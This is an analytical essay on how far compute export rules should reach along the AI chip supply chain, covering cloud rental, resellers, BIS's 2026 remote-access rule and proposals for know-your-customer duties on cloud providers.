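# How far compute rules must reach: chip sellers, cloud providers, resellers and other holders of AI hardware

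## Who stands between a chip maker and the person using the chip

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. For the most advanced models, it comes from data centres that each house tens of thousands of specialised chips. Governments that want to influence these models have mostly regulated the chips, which are physical and easier to count than software. The United States began restricting sales of the most powerful chips to China in October 2022. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* outlines the controls.

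A company can use chips it doesn't hold by renting time on them in somebody else's data centre and sending its work there over a network. This is usually called remote access, and the company renting the chips uses their computing power without receiving the hardware, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips have been able to rent them this way, notably in Southeast Asia (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

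The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers US export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its new rule on rented compute, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule concerns restricted companies, meaning those that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list, Country Group D:5, includes China.

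In the rule and the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS uses "super intelligence" where earlier documents used "artificial intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to change the term. His order, which Hindustan Times printed in full in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines "super intelligence" as US statute already defined "artificial intelligence".

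### From the chip designer to the final user

Six parties may build, sell, house or rent out a server with eight advanced chips before a seventh runs a model on it, although one company often fills several of these roles.

| Party | Owns the hardware? | Controls access? | Knows the final user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Until it sells the chips | Only by choosing whom to supply | Seldom, unless buyers report back |
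| Server maker | Until it sells the server | By shipping or refusing to ship | Knows who placed the order |
| Distributor | Between purchase and resale | By choosing the next buyer | Knows the next buyer |
| Data-centre owner | Owns the building, often not the servers | Controls the doors and the power | Knows its tenant |
| Cloud provider | Usually, or leases it | Yes: opens and closes accounts | Knows whoever signed the contract |
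| Subletting reseller | No, it holds a contract for capacity | Over its own customers' accounts | Knows its own customers |
| Final user | No | Decides what to run | Is the user |

The chain also includes the foundry that fabricates the chip and the firm that packages and tests it, both upstream of the server. BIS set out customer checks for both in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). These checks matter because a restricted company can also design its own chip and pay a foreign foundry to make it, bypassing the rest of the chain.

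A chip designer can influence where its chips go even after it has sold them. Dell and Supermicro build Nvidia's chips into servers, and in late November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told such partners to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Jakarta Post's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026). A designer can give such instructions because server makers depend on it for future deliveries. That leverage weakens with every resale. A distributor may know only its own buyer, and each further sale adds an owner the designer may never have heard of. Each sale also adds an opportunity for diversion, the movement of hardware to an unauthorised user or country.

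A server and the building that houses it may belong to different companies. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud firm, rents space in an Indonesian industrial estate, in a facility owned by another company, PT HDC, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). Such a landlord can count racks and read the electricity meter, but it does not issue the log-ins and may not know who uses them.

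There may also be a lender between the chip maker and the user. Banks and private credit funds have begun to finance the chips themselves as well as the buildings, as reported in The Business Times' *Indosat seeks US$2 billion loan for chip financing in Indonesia*. Such a lender has a financial stake in the hardware but no say in who logs on to it.

The cloud provider sees more of how its chips are used than anyone above it in the chain. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that providers already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their machines. The paper argues that a provider could probably use these to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute the work consumed. The provider could not see what training data the customer used without direct access to the customer's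 code and files.

A cloud provider cannot see who is using its chips when a reseller rents them. If a company rents a thousand chips and sublets them to five others, the provider has only the first company's name on record, and it cannot identify the other five from how the machines are used.

A chip's user can be far removed from its maker, as one reported deal shows. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, had agreed to pay $150 million to use a cluster of Nvidia B300 chips, which it is not allowed to buy. A Southeast Asian cloud company was to provide the chips from a data centre in Indonesia. Moonshot dropped the deal after the November 2026 rule appeared, according to a report by The Information relayed in The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). The cloud company had a contract directly with Moonshot, but if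 a reseller had signed instead, the cloud company would have had to ask who the reseller was acting for.

The businesses at the bottom of the chain therefore know the most about the user, while export law has the most control at the top, where goods cross a border. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the usual attempt to close this gap. They require a business to establish who its customer is, who owns that customer and, in some schemes, what the customer is doing. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on licensed chip exports to China requires the recipient of the chips to screen out unauthorised remote users. The November 2026 rule also requires the seller to obtain evidence of the data centre's own checks.

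### What the customer rents

"Cloud" covers services that give the customer very different degrees of control. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards agency, gives the standard definitions of three layers.

With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage and networking and can run any software it likes, including the operating system, while the provider controls the physical machines. With platform as a service (PaaS), the customer builds or installs its own applications using tools the provider supports, but does not manage the operating system or the servers. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished application, typically through a web browser, and can change little beyond some settings.

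For AI, the difference is roughly between renting the means to make a model and using one that somebody else has made. A developer with enough IaaS capacity can train a model from scratch. A chatbot user also draws on advanced chips in a data centre, but cannot redirect them to another task. Heim and colleagues therefore count IaaS as compute provision, along with PaaS offerings that give the customer enough freedom, but exclude SaaS access to ready-made models. A rule that refers only to "access to computing power" leaves it unclear which of these services it covers.

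Two further traits in Mell and Grance's definition matter for regulation. Cloud services are metered, so a record of how much each customer used already exists. They are also pooled, which means the provider assigns machines to customers as demand shifts. A customer may be able to choose a country or a data centre but generally does not know exactly where its machines are. A rule that depends on location therefore has to rely on the provider, which does know.

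### Kinds of compute provider

A compute provider is any business that lets others use its chips, whatever its size or legal form. The best known are the hyperscalers, the few very large general cloud companies, which include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, as well as Alibaba and Tencent in China. They sell every kind of computing to many customers, and AI is one of several lines of business.

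Neoclouds are newer, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) separates them from hyperscalers and groups them with industrial and enterprise customers. Figures Nvidia published with the call show that hyperscalers accounted for $48.7 billion of data-centre revenue that quarter and the mixed group for $40.3 billion. The mixed group's revenue was $20.1 billion two quarters earlier. Nvidia does not say how much of this comes from neoclouds alone. Still, a rule that covered only hyperscalers would have missed the buyers of about 45 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales that quarter, by value.

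A chip marketplace lists computing capacity that belongs to other people, matches it with customers and takes a fee. It may have a customer's account name and payment method while the host, who owns the machine, has neither. One customer can also assemble a large amount of compute from many small hosts. A rule has to specify whether the marketplace, the host or both count as the provider.

Some developers run their own clusters, so a rule requiring compute providers to check their customers would not cover them. Heim and colleagues therefore extend the term "compute provider" to include companies that use their chips only themselves, so that a large technology company could not escape a rule by describing its use as internal.

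### Export controls, end-use controls and TPP

An export control requires a sender to get government permission before sending an item abroad. The EAR cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within a foreign country. Whether a sender needs a licence usually depends on what the item is and where it is going.

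An end-use control depends on what somebody will do with the item. If two data centres in the same city order the same chip, the seller may need a licence for only one of them, because the seller has "knowledge" that this data centre will put the chip to a restricted use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so avoiding obvious questions does not protect a seller.

Renting fits awkwardly into this scheme because the chip stays where it is. BIS advised in 2009 that a provider of computing capacity is not the exporter of data that a customer produces with it and sends abroad. In 2014 it advised that letting people use software in the cloud, without downloading it, is not an export of that software. Both opinions appear in Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). According to WilmerHale, BIS had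 also advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

The agency has since changed its position. It now maintains that its October 2023 rule, which restricted chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau, covered some rentals all along. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about past deployments contestable. Because the law is tied to exports, the November 2026 rule also does not by its terms reach rentals of chips in data centres inside the United States, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

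To set a threshold, BIS needs a measure of computing power. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which rates a single chip:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of neural network arithmetic, is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula has a factor of two. The formula also multiplies by bit length because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers and would otherwise get a higher rating just for using them. For Nvidia's H100 working with eight-bit numbers, TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips.

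The threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12 million aggregate TPP, which The National Law Review converts into 758 H100s or 223 of the newer B300s. Compute is also commonly measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same amount. By TPP, one B300 equals about 3.4 H100s.

TPP measures speed, but the compute used to train a model is speed multiplied by time. A developer could do the same work on 758 H100s in fifty weeks as on 7,580 in five, provided that both clusters ran equally efficiently. A limit in TPP therefore restricts how much a company can do at once, but a company willing to take longer can still do a lot while staying under the limit.

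### Denial and oversight

Compute rules serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to deny capability to rival states. BIS says the November 2026 rule aims to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips, and it links such models to weapons development and cyber-espionage. The other purpose is to oversee the development of dangerous AI, whoever is developing it. For this purpose, Heim and colleagues want compute providers to keep records, verify what their largest customers are doing and, in some cases, cut them off.

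The scope of a rule depends on whether its purpose is denial or oversight. A denial rule has no reason to cover an American company that trains a very powerful model in its own data centre in Texas, but an oversight rule that left the company out would miss a central case. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s through a reseller in Malaysia, the rental is above the BIS threshold and clearly falls within the purpose of a denial rule. It is small for the purpose of oversight, because frontier developers use tens of thousands of chips, and Heim and colleagues deliberately limit their scheme to the few customers at the frontier.

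Rules that deny compute to restricted companies depend on who the customer is and who owns it, and they have to apply even when those companies use small providers or distant countries. Rules for overseeing how compute is used need to consider what the customer is doing and at what scale. They can leave out most of the market, but they must cover domestic developers and their private clusters.

Displacement, which is activity moving to a less regulated channel instead of stopping, also affects denial and oversight differently. If a restricted company loses one provider and finds another, it still gets its compute, and denial has failed. Oversight can continue after such a move if the new provider keeps the same records under the same duties. Heim and colleagues worry that the new provider might not, and argue that many countries would need to adopt their scheme to stop AI work from migrating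 to places with laxer rules.

Policy has mixed oversight with denial. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. The reporting looks like oversight, but limiting it to foreign customers fits a policy of denial. That limit also left out the American companies that were building many of the most capable systems.

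### The rules since 2022

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced chips and of equipment for making them.
- October 2023: BIS tightens these controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), effective that November.
- January 2024: the Commerce Department proposes that US cloud providers identify their foreign customers.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework for advanced chips.
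- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: the House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), a bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access, by 369 votes to 22.
- November 2026: the rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The scope question

Over these four years, the rules have moved from the sale of chips towards their use. The question is how many of the parties between designer and user a rule must bind to stop an activity rather than shift it to another channel.

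The narrowest position is to control chip sales but not rentals, on the view that a renter at least never takes possession of the chip. Advocates of customer identification would keep large rentals lawful but require cloud providers to identify their large customers and report them to the government. Under a licensing approach, which BIS adopted in November 2026, large-scale rental to a restricted company needs official permission. The widest position places duties on resellers and every later holder of the chips, so the obligations continue to apply after each resale or sublease.

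## The case for controlling chip sales and leaving rental open

Between October 2022 and November 2026, BIS restricted chip sales but did not stop rentals abroad, so US policy in practice was close to what the narrowest position recommends. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that BIS could have restricted these rentals by attaching conditions to chip export licences. Tan thinks officials held back because they judged that remote access was not yet an imminent threat.

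### Who defends open rental

Nvidia has been the most outspoken defender of leaving rental open. When ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, arranged to use 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the family that includes the B300) through a Malaysian cloud operator, an Nvidia spokesperson said that the export rules "by design" let companies build and run clouds outside controlled countries. The spokesperson added in Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* that winning those clouds' business would bring in tens of billions of dollars.

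But Nvidia supports only the half of this position that leaves rental open, because it also wants to sell chips to China. Its lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. A former official of the Semiconductor Industry Association told CBS that Nvidia's general counsel had steered the association into lobbying against stricter sales controls too.

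Trade associations have been more guarded. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2025) wrote to congressional leaders on behalf of 80 member companies that RASA could harm "the competitiveness of U.S. companies". It wanted any such bill limited to a few areas of concern, such as compute power, quantum information science and malicious cyber activity, but did not ask Congress to drop the idea altogether. It also said a Senate version by Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden made some improvements.

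The large cloud companies' interests differ from Nvidia's. In 2025 Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make chip makers offer their best chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia fought the bill, and Congress left it out of that year's defence legislation, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. A cloud company gains when limits on sales force a foreign rival to rent chips instead of buying them, though supporting those limits is not the same as defending open rental.

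The views of the position's supporters in government are harder to determine. Twenty-two House members voted against RASA, but the roll call does not record their reasons. BIS described its November 2026 rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, wording that WilmerHale takes as a sign that executive-branch agencies were split over whether to issue it.

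Tan sets out the case for open rental at length but does not accept it. He concludes that the United States will eventually need some restriction on cloud access if it keeps trying to limit China's access to frontier AI.

### The power to cut off access

One argument for open rental is about keeping options available:

1. A government cannot know in advance how dangerous a foreign developer's work will become, so it should prefer controls that it can tighten later.
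2. Once a chip has left the country, neither the seller nor the seller's government can easily change who uses it or what for.
3. A cloud provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses and can stop supplying it at any time.
4. A government should therefore block sales, allow rentals and hold the power to cut them off in reserve.

Heim and Egan (2023) give the fullest support for the second and third premises in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, their comment to BIS. They argue that an exporter controls a chip's first destination and first buyer but has no direct control over later transfers. A cloud provider can refuse customers from particular countries, recheck a customer's identity during the contract, and meter how much compute the customer uses. If the risk changes, access can be "restricted or shut off at any stage".

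Heim and Egan also point out that a buyer could gather many small shipments of advanced chips into one powerful cluster, even though a few chips alone would give a Chinese company little that it could not already get at home. A rented chip, by contrast, stays with the provider when the contract ends. Heim and Egan acknowledge that a government can still act after a sale by imposing sanctions when it discovers that a chip has been diverted, and that future chips might contain mechanisms that limit their use.

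Tan also argues against cutting off Chinese renters while the danger is small, because the United States "can pull this lever only once". Acting early would gain little and give the renters a reason to develop their own supply, so the United States would have less to threaten them with when the danger is greater. Open rental might also help American intelligence agencies, because US law lets them collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Tan doubts how much this helps in practice. He thinks Chinese companies mostly rent in third countries because Washington has less power to collect intelligence there.

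The trouble with this argument is that a customer who trains a model on rented chips still has the model's weights after the rental ends. The weights are a file of numbers that the customer can copy and run on other chips. To prevent a model from being trained, a government has to act before training finishes, and it may not have long. Executive Order 14110 set 10²⁶ operations as the initial threshold for reporting a foreign customer's training run. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 20,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about ten weeks.

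By comparison, the November 2026 rule gives companies that already rent computing power above the threshold to restricted companies 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). This transition period is a one-off, and a government could move faster in an emergency. But a developer that started such a run on the day the rule took effect could have finished it two weeks before the period ended.

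Cutting off access does more damage to a company that rents chips to run a finished model, because it needs them every day to serve its users. Moonshot has discussed renting 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe for this purpose, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Tom's Hardware). If its provider closed the account, Moonshot would have to find other chips or serve fewer people. Revocability is therefore a stronger reason to leave rental open for running models than for training them.

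The second premise, that a chip is beyond the seller's control once it has left the country, also applies to an American chip that a Malaysian cloud company has bought and rents out. The company can close a customer's account, but the US government has to persuade or compel the company to do so.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud firm accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China, shows how slowly enforcement can move. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales. By June 2025 Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to a government statement quoted in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Whatever the investigation finds, refusing to sell a company more chips doesn't stop it from using the ones it already has.

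The US government has more practical power over data centres on its own soil, since the chips never leave the country. But Tan notes that export law gives BIS few tools to restrict remote access there. RASA would give BIS that authority. *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, stresses that it would extend existing powers to remote access without itself creating new restrictions. People who favour leaving rental open because the government can close it later therefore have a reason to support the bill.

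Even with the legal power, a government needs to know whom to cut off. If a customer rents through a shell company, closing the accounts of known Chinese developers will miss it. Heim and Egan recognised this and used the cut-off argument to support targeted oversight rather than unregulated rental. They wanted cloud providers to verify their largest customers and to refuse large amounts of compute to organisations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties that face special export restrictions. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers "at this stage", partly because the models of 2023 had not yet proved dangerous enough to justify one, and said the government should widen the restrictions if that changed.

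Heim was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and Egan was at Harvard, but they wrote the comment in their own names. The comment supports the claim that rental is easier to control than sale, but the control it describes depends on customer checks, which the narrowest position leaves out.

### Keeping foreign developers dependent

The argument from dependence appeals most to the companies that make the chips. In January 2025 Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, complained that the AI Diffusion Rule would end up "pushing the world to alternative technologies", in a statement printed in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions*. He was attacking limits on how many chips each country could buy, but the same reasoning applies to rental:

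1. Developers who rent American chips provide income for American companies and build their software to work with American technology.
2. If these developers lose access, they will spend the money on other chips, probably Chinese ones, and adapt their software.
3. The United States gains more from their money and dependence than it loses by letting them use its chips.
4. It should therefore leave rental open.

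Rental money usually reaches the chip maker indirectly. Tan cites a deal in which the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. The provider needs Nvidia's chips to fulfil the contract. Nvidia made the point more generally in November 2026, saying that US policy had long encouraged "every cloud to build on American infrastructure" and to compete for business everywhere (TechRadar, *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*).

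*2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that the Biden administration deliberately let Chinese companies rent from American clouds. On this reading, the aim was to make these companies more dependent on the United States, so that cutting them off later would be relatively easy.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the hardest to establish. A developer becomes dependent on rented chips only if they are good enough for important work. But the more important the work is, the more the rental undermines a policy of denying China advanced AI. When a Chinese developer rents Nvidia's chips, Nvidia earns money, but an American AI company may face a stronger competitor. Tan reports that supporters of cloud controls object that remote access gives Chinese developers time to catch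 up with American ones instead of securing their loyalty.

Open rental can weaken the bargaining power that the United States gets from controlling chip sales. In negotiations with Beijing, Washington secured continued access to Chinese rare earth minerals partly by suspending a recent expansion of its export rules. Tan suggests that permission to buy chips is worth less to Beijing when Chinese companies can rent better ones abroad. If the United States restricted rental, it could ask for more in return for a licence to buy. Restricting rental might also provoke retaliation, and Tan notes that China controls 93 per cent of the world's magnet manufacturing.

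There is some evidence that Chinese developers are attached to American chips. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, as saying that Chinese developers still tell him they prefer Nvidia's. But Beijing was already requiring Chinese technology companies to use more domestic chips while they could still rent chips abroad. Renting may have slowed the shift to domestic chips, but it did not remove the political reasons for it.

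Someone who wants foreign developers to depend on American technology can still support conditions on rental. The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar goal and pursued it through licences. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes one aim of the rule as locking other countries into American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. To qualify for certain licences, cloud providers would have had to submit plans for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centres. The disagreement was over whether conditions would make customers more dependent or drive them away.

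### The cost to small providers

Customer checks cost money. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, a note for the law firm Crowell, expects that complying with rules under RASA would take more thorough due diligence, customer verification and documentation of individual transactions. Opponents of wide duties can argue from these costs as follows:

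1. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed: a provider needs lawyers and a system for checking customers whether it has 50 customers or 50,000.
2. A hyperscaler can spread this cost over far more business than a small neocloud can.
3. Duties on every provider therefore drive business towards a few large companies and make it harder for new ones to compete.
4. A government that wants a competitive cloud market should regulate the sale of chips and leave rental alone.

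Defenders of this argument can point to the AI Diffusion Rule, which Patel and colleagues called "regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". Approved American companies could have built data centres in most countries without using up those countries' chip quotas, while local providers competed for the chips within the quotas. To win approval, a company would have had to meet 19 certification and policy requirements and get the agreement of four government departments, which would have been easier with a large compliance staff.

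But Patel and colleagues predicted that the effect on a company would depend on where it planned to build as well as on its size. They expected most of the largest neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, to be unaffected. They thought Oracle, a very large American company, had the most to lose, because too much of its planned capacity was in countries where the rules limited it. Microsoft would have come close to the limit in Malaysia. Goujon and colleagues also note that American hyperscalers would have escaped the country quotas but faced other limits, including a requirement to keep at least half of their advanced compute in the United States.

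The rule also exempted small buyers, so a company in a country with a quota could have bought up to 1,699 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody can check these predictions against what happened. The advantages for hyperscalers also came mostly from quotas and approved status, not from the cost of identifying customers. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that a duty to identify customers would concentrate the market.

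Controls on sales can favour large companies too. Besides giving American buyers priority, the GAIN AI Act would have made it easier to ship advanced chips to American-owned data centres in places such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Bloomberg's *White House urges Congress to block bill curbing Nvidia's China chip sales* (2025). A local provider in either country would have faced better-supplied American competitors even if rental were unregulated.

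A government can reduce the burden on small providers by setting a threshold. Under the November 2026 rule, which adds up the chips in linked data centres, a provider with 500 H100s in total would stay below the limit whoever its customers were. It might still have to answer questions. According to Jones Day, chip suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has restricted companies among its customers, and must treat a refusal as a warning sign.

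Suppliers may ignore the threshold, however. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* relays a CNBC report that some sellers of Nvidia chips have told neoclouds they cannot buy any if they rent even a small share of their capacity to Chinese customers. A seller would lose little by turning away a small customer, and could face a penalty if it misjudged a sale. The smallest providers could therefore lose their supply of chips, even though the rule was meant to spare them.

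Leaving rental unregulated would not necessarily protect small providers from restrictions. In the summer of 2026, months before the rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly began telling cloud providers that they must earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue from customers outside China to make new deals. A Singapore provider was struggling to find enough such customers outside the United States, according to TechRadar's summary of the Financial Times' report. Nvidia had also warned its buyers that RASA could expose them to legal action, according to a CNBC report relayed in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*. The prospect of regulation may have contributed to Nvidia's caution, but small providers faced these private restrictions while the law still left rental open.

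The cost to government is a stronger objection to wide duties. ITI wants Congress to ensure that BIS can enforce its existing controls before adding new ones, and it supports a proposed $122 million increase in the agency's budget. Tan cites findings by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, that BIS already struggles to check whether exported hardware stays where it should. If BIS cannot enforce a duty, only honest providers will pay to comply with it. A threshold also helps here because it leaves BIS fewer rentals to examine, though customers may try to stay under it.

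### What would have to be true

Whether a government can safely stop at the sale of chips depends on several questions of fact:

- How much can a restricted company do with rented chips? If it can train the same models as it could on chips of its own, a ban on sales denies it little.
- Can a government find out about a dangerous training run and stop it before the customer has the finished model, including when the chips belong to a foreign provider?
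- Will cloud providers learn who their large customers are, and who stands behind them, if no law requires it?
- Do developers who rent American chips put off switching to Chinese ones, and for long enough to justify what they achieve in the meantime?
- Would customer checks still drive small providers out of the market if the law exempted small rentals and chip sellers honoured the exemption?

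## The case for making cloud providers identify and report large customers

A government that leaves compute rental open still needs to know who is renting. Egan and Heim, who also wrote the comment to BIS, pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that American cloud providers then had no duty to verify a customer's identity before supplying advanced compute. They propose a scheme that would create one. Providers would refuse compute only in particular cases, so most large customers would keep their access, and the government could find out who the riskiest of them were.

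Egan and Heim oppose a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they expect would be hard to enforce. They would first have cloud providers identify their customers, since any restriction the government later chose would depend on that information.

### Egan and Heim's scheme, step by step

The scheme applies to compute providers. Egan and Heim expect most of these to be cloud companies, but they leave open whether the term should also cover hardware suppliers and companies that run large clusters for their own use.

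A provider's duties begin when a customer's compute use reaches a threshold. Egan and Heim would count the total number of operations, so a customer could not stay under the limit by using fewer chips for longer, as it can with BIS's limit on aggregate TPP. They suggest initially setting the threshold at the compute used to train GPT-4, which was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time and cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that level in 2023. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less compute.

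Billing records show chip-hours, which a provider would have to convert into operations. If H100s ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, as assumed earlier, a customer would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in Executive Order 14110 after about 35 million chip-hours. A provider that assumed full speed would calculate that the customer had reached it after only 14 million. A rule would need to specify which speed to assume.

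Egan and Heim suggest that providers warn customers at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. They expect this to be rare, because a customer that wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team first. They also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or clearly above it. Rented compute is still an imprecise guide to a model's size, because a developer's total use, including experiments, may be two to four times what the training itself takes.

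The checks resemble those banks do. A provider would collect the customer's proof of incorporation and the names of its directors, and identify the people who own or control it. It would check these details against government registries and ask in general terms what the compute was for. If the customer planned to sublet the compute, the provider would also check the subtenants where relevant. It would then watch for changes, such as use that looked more like training by a customer that had said it would run a finished model.

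Providers would not have to report every large customer to the government, only those that matched a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim suggest several possible signs:

- The customer appears on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List.
- Its owners, directors or board members have strong ties to a country of concern.
- It connects from internet addresses in such a country, or exchanges large amounts of data with it.
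- It cannot show clearly where its money comes from.
- It asks for far more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

The last sign could apply to a developer from any country, including the United States, so the scheme is useful for oversight as well as for denying access. The signs about foreign ties are broad enough that a company could match the profile because one of its senior managers was affiliated with a research institution in China, even if the company had no plan to share its work.

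The government's options after receiving a report would depend on which rules it had adopted. Egan and Heim want a new unit in the Commerce Department that could order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer that broke the scheme's rules. BIS could restrict compute that supported a foreign military or intelligence service. Organisations on the Entity List would need a licence for any compute above the threshold. The scheme could also support domestic safety rules. For example, before giving a developer access, a provider might ask it to confirm that it followed required security standards.

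Banking also shows that a reporting duty can be ignored if the government does not enforce it. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their duties under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reporting. Compliance also became expensive, and financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on it in 2022. Egan and Heim expect their scheme to cost far less because it would involve only a few customers and some of the best-resourced providers, but they give no estimate.

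They also want the United States to persuade other countries to adopt similar checks, because customers who value privacy might otherwise move to foreign providers. In 2023 they expected the UK to be especially concerned about the regulatory burden, and Japan to find the national security argument more persuasive than the public safety argument.

### What else a provider could do

Cloud providers could do more than check customers' identities. Heim and colleagues describe four roles for them. As an example, suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips to train a frontier model.

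- **Securing:** The provider protects the data centre and its network, for example to prevent an attacker from stealing the model's weights.
- **Record keeping:** The provider keeps figures on how much compute the developer has used. An agency could use them to look for a training run that should have been reported under Executive Order 14110.
- **Verification:** The developer tells the government how much compute the training took, and the provider confirms the figure from its own data.
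- **Enforcement:** If the law required a licence for such a model and the developer had none, the provider would refuse to run it.

Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to airlines, which keep passenger records, verify identities and sometimes deny boarding. Governments already give private companies such duties because the companies deal with the public directly.

The roles can be adopted separately. A government that mainly wants visibility can require records and verification while using enforcement sparingly. It would still need to decide what counts as a violation, because checking for a licence is very different from having to judge independently whether a model is dangerous. Heim and colleagues present their proposal as a supplement to rules on AI developers, and those rules would have to define the violations.

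### The US proposal of January 2024

The United States came close to requiring cloud providers to identify their customers in January 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule drew on two executive orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services under false or hidden identities. Executive Order 14110 added foreign resellers and the training of large AI models. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate transactions in response to foreign threats.

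The identification duty was much wider than the one Egan and Heim had proposed. It had no compute threshold and applied to every American provider of infrastructure as a service, including American resellers. BIS defined that service broadly enough to cover free trials and tools that deliver web pages. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used. They would have had to verify identities only for foreign customers and for any foreign individual who controlled a customer or owned at least 25 per cent of it.

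American providers would also have been responsible for their foreign resellers. They could have worked only with resellers that ran an identification programme to the same standard, and would have had to give BIS a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request. A provider that received evidence that a reseller was not carrying out its programme would have had 30 days to end the relationship. Foreign resellers would therefore have faced American requirements through their contracts with American providers.

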